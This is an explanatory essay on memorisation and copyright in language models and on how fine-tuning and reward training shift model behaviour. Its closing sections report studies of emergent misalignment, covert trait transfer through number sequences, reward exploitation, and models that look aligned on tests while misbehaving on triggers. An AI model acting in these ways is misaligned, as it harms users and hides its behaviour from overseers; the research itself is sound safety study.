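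This reply answers the general claim that reproduction is unreliable evidence, but it doesn't refute the experiment by Morris and colleagues, which in effect made the same kind of comparison and found no difference on large sets without duplicates. Ordinary training data contains duplicates, and books such as *Harry Potter* probably occur in it many times, in whole or in part. A typical passage that occurs once may therefore be no easier to reproduce than new text, even though a popular novel is far easier.

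The earlier book study also supports the use of long targets. Cooper and colleagues tested a model on about 62,000 passages from *Great Big Beautiful Life*, a novel published in 2025, after the model's 2024 training cutoff. Apart from the copyright notice and popular quotations, even the most probable target had about a one in 10 quadrillion chance of exact reproduction, 13 orders of magnitude below the 0.1% minimum for extraction.

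### Memorised but too improbable to generate

Models assign such low probabilities to unseen prose that a passage can show signs of memorisation even when its own probability is far too low for anyone to generate it in practice. Cooper and colleagues studied this in the 2026 comparison by pairing each of four books in Llama 3.1 70B's training data with a newer book by the same author. They set the threshold for each pair at the highest probability of any 50-token target in the newer book.

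They first had to remove quotations of older material from the newer books. For example, *Sunrise on the Reaping*, the control for *The Hunger Games*, repeatedly quotes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven", which was probably in the training data. After they removed these quotations, the thresholds were between 10^-27 and 10^-21.

By this standard, the model had memorised 31.3% of *We Were Eight Years in Power*, 53.3% of *The Hunger Games* and 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*. In the fourth book, *Killer Instinct*, only one passage exceeded the threshold.

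The threshold for *The Da Vinci Code* was 10^-21, which corresponds to an average probability of 38% per token over 50 tokens. The model predicts these passages much better than even the most predictable passage of the newer book, but its predictions of individual words are still far from certain.

It takes about 3/p attempts for a passage with probability p to have a 95% chance of appearing at least once. If p is 10^-21, that is 3 × 10^21 attempts, which would take nearly seven times the age of the universe at a thousand per second. With 100,000 attempts, only passages with a probability of at least about 0.003% reach a 95% chance. These cover 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* if only exact copies count, and at least 18.7% if up to five edits are allowed. Cooper and colleagues propose calling text "extractably memorised" only if it exceeds the threshold and is likely to appear within a realistic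 number of attempts.

The 68.5% figure is less certain than the Wikipedia figures because it depends on a single control book, and the method doesn't give a false-positive rate. If the newer novel were harder to predict because of its style, the threshold would be too low. But raising the threshold 100,000-fold still leaves 55.6% of *The Da Vinci Code* above it, so a small mismatch between the two books would not change the result much.

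Copyright law has no settled way to treat text that a model reproduces only some of the time. In US law, a copy is an object that holds a work stably enough for people to perceive or reproduce it. A computer file meets this definition because it gives the same result each time. A model that produces a passage once in 1,000 attempts is harder to classify, because the other 999 continuations come from the same parameters and few people would say that the model contains copies of them all. But the memorised continuation may be far more probable than any of the others. Lemley and Cooper tentatively conclude that US courts will find a copy only where extraction is straightforward, as it is for *Harry Potter* in Llama 3.1 70B but not for *Sandman Slim*. In November 2025, a Munich court ruled that ChatGPT contained copies of song lyrics. An English court ruled that year that the image generator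 Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy of Getty's images. As of August 2026, the Munich ruling was under appeal and no US court had decided whether a model can itself be a copy of a work it has memorised.

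## How fine-tuning on chosen outputs shifts a model

Before releasing a chatbot, developers usually train it further on a much smaller set of examples. In supervised fine-tuning, each example is a prompt with a chosen answer, and the model trains on the answer with the usual cross-entropy loss. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers, a program or another model gives each one a score called the reward, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable.

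A model's capacity hardly limits what it can store during fine-tuning. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The supervised training set had about 13,000 prompts. If each answer had 200 tokens, with 2.6 bits of unpredictable information per token, the set held about 7 million bits. The smallest InstructGPT model had 1.3 billion parameters, so at an estimated 3.6 bits per parameter, the set would take up about 0.15% of its capacity.

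Fine-tuning can also change how a model responds to prompts unlike those in its fine-tuning data. InstructGPT, for example, became better at following instructions about code and instructions in languages other than English, although both were very rare in its fine-tuning data.

### How training on one answer changes another

All of a model's answers depend on the same parameters, so a training step on one answer changes the probabilities of others. Let a be the answer in the training set and b any other answer, to the same prompt or a different one. A step of size η moves the parameters in the direction that raises log p(a) fastest:

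Change in parameters = η × ∇log p(a)

Here ∇log p(a) is the gradient, a list that gives, for each parameter, how fast log p(a) rises as that parameter increases. For a small step, the change in log p(b) is its own gradient times the change in the parameters:

Change in log p(b) ≈ η × ∇log p(a) · ∇log p(b)

The dot stands for the inner product, which multiplies the matching entries of two lists and adds up the results. If both answers become more probable when the same parameters move in the same direction, the product is positive, and training on a makes b more probable too. If a and b are the same answer, the product is a sum of squares, so it can't be negative.

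Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, each with three features. Answers A and B share two features, such as a friendly tone and a numbered list, while C shares none with either. The model has one parameter per feature, and an answer's raw score is the sum of its features' parameters. At the start, A and B each have a probability of 10% and C has 80%.

In this model, the gradient for an answer is its list of features minus the average list, weighted by probability. The inner product is 4.02 for A with itself, 3.02 for A with B and −0.88 for A with C. A step of size 0.1 on answer A should therefore change the three log probabilities by about +0.40, +0.30 and −0.09. These are the exact probabilities as training on A continues:

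| Steps on answer A | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 80% |
| 1 | 15% | 13% | 72% |
| 7 | 46% | 24% | 30% |
| 50 | 88% | 9% | 3% |

Answer B never appears in training, but its probability more than doubles at first because it shares features with A, the training answer. It then falls, because A has a feature that B lacks and the probabilities must add up to 1. Brief training therefore raises the probability of a group of similar answers, before longer training concentrates it on the exact answer in the training set.

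Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, splits the inner product into three factors. The first is the gap between the model's current probabilities and the training target, which shrinks as the model learns the answer. The second is the similarity of the two examples, measured by how the raw scores depend on the parameters. The third accounts for probabilities having to add up to 1. A network that reads handwritten digits shows the effect of similarity. After a training step on a picture of a 4, the network assigns a higher probability to "4" when shown a 9, but its predictions for pictures of a 0 hardly change.

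### Measuring the spillover

Ren and Sutherland (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, looked for the same pattern in language models. They fine-tuned six models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 prompts, each paired with an answer that people had preferred. For 500 of these prompts, they tracked the log probabilities of other possible answers as well, including rephrasings, rejected answers and the preferred answer with its words in random order.

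The preferred answers became steadily more probable. The probability of rephrasings and other grammatical answers first rose and then fell, like that of answer B in the example. The scrambled answers became less probable throughout, which suggests that they were too different from the preferred answers for the training to make them more probable.

During fine-tuning, the log probability of giving a prompt the preferred answer to a different training prompt kept rising. This wrong answer became more likely because it resembled the right one and because the model was also being trained to give it to its own prompt. Ren and Sutherland propose that this explains some false statements after fine-tuning, where a model answers one question with a phrase or fact from the answer to another. This remains a hypothesis, because a rise in the log probability of a very unlikely answer doesn't mean that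 the model will generate it.

### Small sets and many epochs

Developers often go through a fine-tuning set several times, which gives the model a chance to memorise it. Ouyang and colleagues trained their supervised models for 16 epochs. The held-out loss began to rise after the first epoch, a sign of overfitting, but further epochs improved both the ratings people gave the models' answers and the ratings predicted by a separate model. The researchers used the predicted ratings, not the loss, to choose the final models. Loss and ratings can disagree because the loss also penalises overconfidence, while the raters saw only the generated text.

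Memorisation can also make progress on the training set misleading. In *What Do Learning Dynamics Reveal About Generalization in LLM Mathematical Reasoning?*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2025) note that language models fit fine-tuning data very well but often struggle with unseen problems. Once a model can copy the reasoning steps of a training solution exactly, a correct answer to that problem is weak evidence that it can solve others. They therefore measured accuracy on training problems before the model began copying, and used it to choose further training data. Concentrating on problems where this accuracy was low made training 1.5 to 2 times as data-efficient as adding random problems.

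Repeating examples can still help, as it does at first in pretraining. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter model on long worked solutions to mathematics problems. They compared eight epochs on about 2,500 solutions with one epoch on about 20,000, using the same number of steps and batch size. The smaller, repeated set gave better results on eight of nine benchmarks. On problems from the AIME, a mathematics competition for school students, accuracy was 61.7% with the smaller set and 48.0% with the larger one.

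The model eventually got worse at nearly everything, including mathematics, when it was trained on the same 20,000 solutions for 16 epochs at twice the usual learning rate, without lowering the rate over time. Training for 16 epochs at the usual learning rate, gradually lowered, did not cause this damage. The harm from repeating data depends on the training settings, as it does in pretraining.

#### New facts

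Facts that a model did not learn in pretraining are harder to add. Gekhman and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a model on a mix of questions whose answers it already knew and questions whose answers were new to it. The model learned the new facts much more slowly, and as it learned them, it gave more wrong answers about facts it had known before. Zhang and Wu (2024), in *Dissecting Learning and Forgetting in Language Model Finetuning*, also found that models learn factual knowledge slowly in fine-tuning and need considerable capacity to do so.

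The gradient formula may explain why learning is slow. An arbitrary fact, such as a stranger's birthday, shares little with other answers apart from its form, so training on other examples does little to raise its probability. The habit of answering such questions confidently does carry over, which could explain the extra errors. This cause of false statements would be different from the link with calibration in pretraining. In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Dang, Hu and colleagues say the mechanism is still not well enough understood, and they built a set of artificial biographies to study it under controlled conditions.

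### Training by reward

A reward tells the model how good an answer is but doesn't supply the answer. If training did nothing but maximise the reward, the best model would give all its probability to the highest-scoring answers, even if they scored well only because of errors in the reward. Developers therefore often subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model:

Objective = average reward − β × divergence of the new model from the original

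The divergence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Let p₀(y) be the original probability of answer y, p(y) the new one and r(y) the reward. At the maximum, the derivative of the objective with respect to each p(y) must be zero, with a constant λ added to keep the sum of the probabilities at 1:

r(y) − β × [ln(p(y)/p₀(y)) + 1] + λ = 0

Solving for p(y) gives

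p(y) = p₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) describes the result as the original model, tilted exponentially by the reward. The formula is much older than language models. According to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), physicists know it as the Boltzmann distribution, and researchers in control theory had derived it by 2007.

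Suppose that one answer has an original probability of 1% and a reward of 1, and that all other answers have a reward of 0. With β = 0.5, the formula multiplies the 1% by e², or 7.39. After division by Z = 0.0739 + 0.99 = 1.0639, the new probability is 6.9%. A weaker penalty allows a much larger change:

| β | New probability of the rewarded answer |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% |
| 0.5 | 6.9% |
| 0.2 | 60% |
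| 0.1 | 99.6% |

If two answers have the same reward, the formula multiplies both by the same factor. So if one correct answer was ten times as probable as another, it stays ten times as probable, even when β is tiny. If every correct answer has a reward of 1 and the rest have 0, the ideal result is a model that gives only correct answers, in the same proportions as before.

### When reward training collapses onto a few answers

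*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the ideal model gives every answer a probability above zero, and concludes that the model cannot collapse onto a few answers. This guarantee is weak because those probabilities can be very close to zero. With β = 0.1 in the example, the total probability of the other answers falls from 99% to 0.4%.

Small differences in reward can cause collapse. If two good answers score 1.0 and 0.9 and β is 0.01, the formula favours the higher-scoring one by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), training without any penalty can collapse onto a narrow set of answers that exploit errors in the reward model.

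Even when all correct answers score the same, training may not produce a model that is always correct and still as varied as before. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that a real network often can't represent such a model. Suppose the network can represent only two models. One gives varied answers, is correct 95% of the time and has a divergence of 1 nat from the original model. The other always gives the same correct answer, which originally had a probability of 1%, so its divergence is ln 100, or about 4.6 nats. The objective is the fraction of correct answers minus β times the divergence. At β = 0.1, it is 0.85 for the varied model and 0.54 for the repetitive one. At β = 0.01, it is 0.940 and 0.954, so the repetitive model scores higher. We can use this argument to predict the direction of the effect, but not its size in any particular training run.

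Lowering the probability of bad answers can also concentrate probability on the answer that was already most likely. Suppose four answers have probabilities of 60%, 30%, 9% and 1%, and training lowers the raw score of the 1% answer. The gradient also raises the other raw scores, each in proportion to its answer's probability. After one step of size 1, the probabilities are 68%, 25%, 6% and 0.2%. The 30% and 9% answers have become less likely, although training penalized only the 1% answer.

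Ren and Sutherland found what they call the squeezing effect in direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains on pairs of answers and raises the probability of the preferred one relative to the rejected one. When DPO ran for too long, even the preferred answers became less probable, and the probability moved to the text that greedy decoding would produce. The effect comes from how DPO handles rejected answers from a fixed dataset, so the result doesn't carry over directly to all reward training.

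Yue and colleagues (2025) found that training models with rewards for correct answers narrowed their outputs. The trained models solved more problems than the original models when given one attempt at each, but fewer when given many attempts. Reward training had made some correct solutions much more likely but had apparently made others too rare to find.

### Does supervised training memorise and reward training generalise?

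*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning on tasks whose rules changed between training and testing. In a card game, the model had to use arithmetic to make 24 from the values of four cards. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test, where the prompt stated the new rule. A navigation task used compass directions such as "north" in training and relative ones such as "left" in the test.

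They used a model with 11 billion parameters and gave it some supervised training before the reward training began. The table shows results under the changed rules, as the success rate for the card game and the accuracy per step for navigation:

| Task | Starting model | After supervised training | After reward training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Card game, images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
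| Navigation, text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation, images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

The contrast is large, but accuracy under new rules does not directly measure memorisation. Chu and colleagues define memorisation as the ability to generate near-exact copies of training examples, and a model can score poorly under new rules without having that ability.

#### A fixed prompt

Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, reproduced the failure in the card game and in Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. They trained models to answer with "up", "down", "left" and "right", then changed the instructions so that the numbers 1 to 4 stood for the moves. Success under the new instructions rose briefly and then fell almost to zero.

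To find out why, they kept the new instructions but scored the answers by the old rules, and the models did almost as well as on the original task. The models could still solve the puzzles but were ignoring the instruction about how to name the moves. That part of the prompt had always been the same in training, so using it could never lower the loss.

Lin and colleagues then replaced the names of the moves with different random words in each training example and defined them in the prompt. The model succeeded much more often with unseen names, and its success under the old rules collapsed, as expected if it was now following the prompt. It still struggled with larger puzzles with more boxes until the training answers also included written reasoning. With both changes, supervised training matched or exceeded reward training on these tasks.

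#### Stopping too early

In Ren and colleagues' mathematics experiments, the model's results outside mathematics were mixed after one epoch, as in earlier studies. Over eight epochs, many fell and then rose above their starting level, so researchers who stopped during the dip would have concluded that supervised training doesn't generalise. Accuracy rose from 44.1% to 63.3% on a benchmark of graduate-level science questions, and from 37.5% to 55.1% on a programming benchmark.

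The kind of training data mattered as much as the amount. Training on worked solutions to a simple arithmetic game, with no other mathematics in the set, raised accuracy on the AIME problems from 14.7% to 41.7%. The solutions included steps that are useful in many kinds of problems, such as checking a result and going back after a mistake. Training on low-quality solutions to real mathematics problems cut accuracy on the programming benchmark to 20.4%. Weaker models gained little from the good solutions and tended to copy their length.

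Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, made the comparison fairer in another way, by drawing the answers for supervised training from as many attempts as reward training generates. Supervised training then generalised as well as reward training, and better when the answers came from a careful mixture of sources. The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) also concludes that poor generalisation may come from unfavourable training conditions rather than the method itself. Chu and colleagues' result is best read as a finding about supervised training on narrow data with a fixed prompt, which is a common way to use it.

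### Narrow training with broad effects

Spillover can also be unwelcome. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 coding examples whose answers contained security flaws without mentioning them. The resulting model gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. The effect did not appear when the training prompts asked for the same flawed code for a computer security class.

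Later work has reproduced this effect with other models and data. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 on risky financial advice raised the share of misaligned answers to unrelated questions from 0% to 40.7%.

But *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) tested 12 open models and found the effect consistently in only two, both with more than 200 billion parameters. The models usually learned the intended task before their other answers changed. Stopping training early avoided the problem in most cases and kept over 90% of the performance on the task.

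Small details of the data matter too. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that a difference in answer length caused most of the apparent recovery when misaligned models were trained on a few harmless examples. With answers of equal length, the models could repeatedly become misaligned and recover.

Researchers disagree about why such narrow data has broad effects. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) lists three kinds of explanation: fine-tuning strengthens a harmful persona already in the model, the model picks up the intent that the data implies, or the cause lies in the training process itself. The security-class control supports the intent explanation, since the code was the same and only the stated purpose differed. It also fits the persona explanation, because code written to deceive a user may strengthen a harmful persona more than code written for a lesson.

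All three explanations are compatible with the gradient formula, which requires only that the flawed code and the hostile answers depend on some of the same parameters in the same way. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence of such overlap. It reports that fine-tuning shifted models' internal activity in similar directions for the training prompts and the unrelated test questions. Activity recorded before the fine-tuning also helped predict which questions would get misaligned answers afterwards.

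### Traits passed on through unrelated data

Training data can change a model's behaviour even when nothing in the text refers to that behaviour. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues gave a "teacher" model a trait, such as naming the owl as its favourite animal, and had it generate sequences of numbers. They removed every sequence that broke strict formatting rules and trained a "student" model on the rest. The student then named the owl about 60% of the time, up from 12%. The researchers called this effect subliminal learning. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) reports that the filter removed 23% to 38% of the number sequences and that each student trained on 10,000 of the remainder.

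A short calculation shows how this is possible if both models start from the same parameters. Let d be the small change in parameters that gave the teacher its trait. On the number prompts, this change shifts the teacher's outputs by about J × d, where J is a table of how strongly each output depends on each parameter. A small training step that reduces the squared difference between the student's and teacher's outputs changes the student's parameters by a positive multiple of Jᵀ × J × d, where Jᵀ is J with rows and columns swapped. The inner product of this step with d is a positive multiple of the squared length of J × d, so it can't be negative. Learning to imitate the numbers therefore tends to move the student's parameters toward the teacher's, and so the student toward the trait.

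The calculation doesn't give the strength of the effect, and experiments since then have had mixed results. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), the teacher paraphrased ordinary sentences instead of generating numbers. Of five animal preferences, two passed to the student strongly, two weakly and one not measurably.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, attribute subliminal learning to LoRA, a common fine-tuning shortcut. LoRA leaves the original parameters fixed and trains small added tables of numbers, whose size depends on a setting called the rank. Traits transferred best at intermediate ranks and did not transfer when fine-tuning changed every parameter. Transfer also depended on whether training and testing used the same surrounding text, such as the system prompt.

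Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, found that a trait can also pass through rewards. A judge model with a hidden preference scored a student's answers, and the student acquired the preference although it never trained on text by the judge. The transfer disappeared when they removed only the difference between this judge's scores and those of other judges. They also detected no transfer from judges built on a different model. Overall, the evidence suggests that subliminal learning does occur but is easily disrupted.

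### What behaviour can't show about the cause

Most of these experiments compare a model's answers before and after fine-tuning, but different internal changes can produce the same answers. Suppose a model gives two answers with equal probability before fine-tuning, and with probabilities of 75% and 25% afterward. Training could have raised the first answer's raw score by ln 3 or lowered the second's by the same amount. Softmax turns both changes into the same probabilities, so no number of samples from that prompt could distinguish them. The two resulting models could still respond differently to other prompts, because the changed parameters affect those answers too.

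A test can also make one change in behaviour look like another. In the Sokoban experiment, failure under new instructions looked like a lack of skill until the researchers changed the scoring. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* reports that changing the judge or threshold substantially shifts the measured rate of emergent misalignment, even when the answers are the same. The usual score also doesn't separate harmful behaviour from a general loss of ability.

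A model that behaves well on a test may still be misaligned. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reviews several attempts to prevent emergent misalignment. Three methods reduced misalignment overall, but particular triggers still produced it, including some harmless prompts. Early stopping removed the behaviour in one model but only suppressed its expression in another. A standard set of questions would not have distinguished these outcomes.

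Researchers get stronger evidence about causes when they change one suspected factor and keep the rest the same, as Kim and Choi did with the judges' scores. They can also intervene inside a model. In the financial advice experiment, adding a direction associated with honesty to the model's internal activity cut the share of misaligned answers from 40.7% to between 20.8% and 24.2%, depending on the method. The direction can evidently influence the behaviour, but a partial reduction doesn't establish that fine-tuning caused the misalignment by changing that direction.
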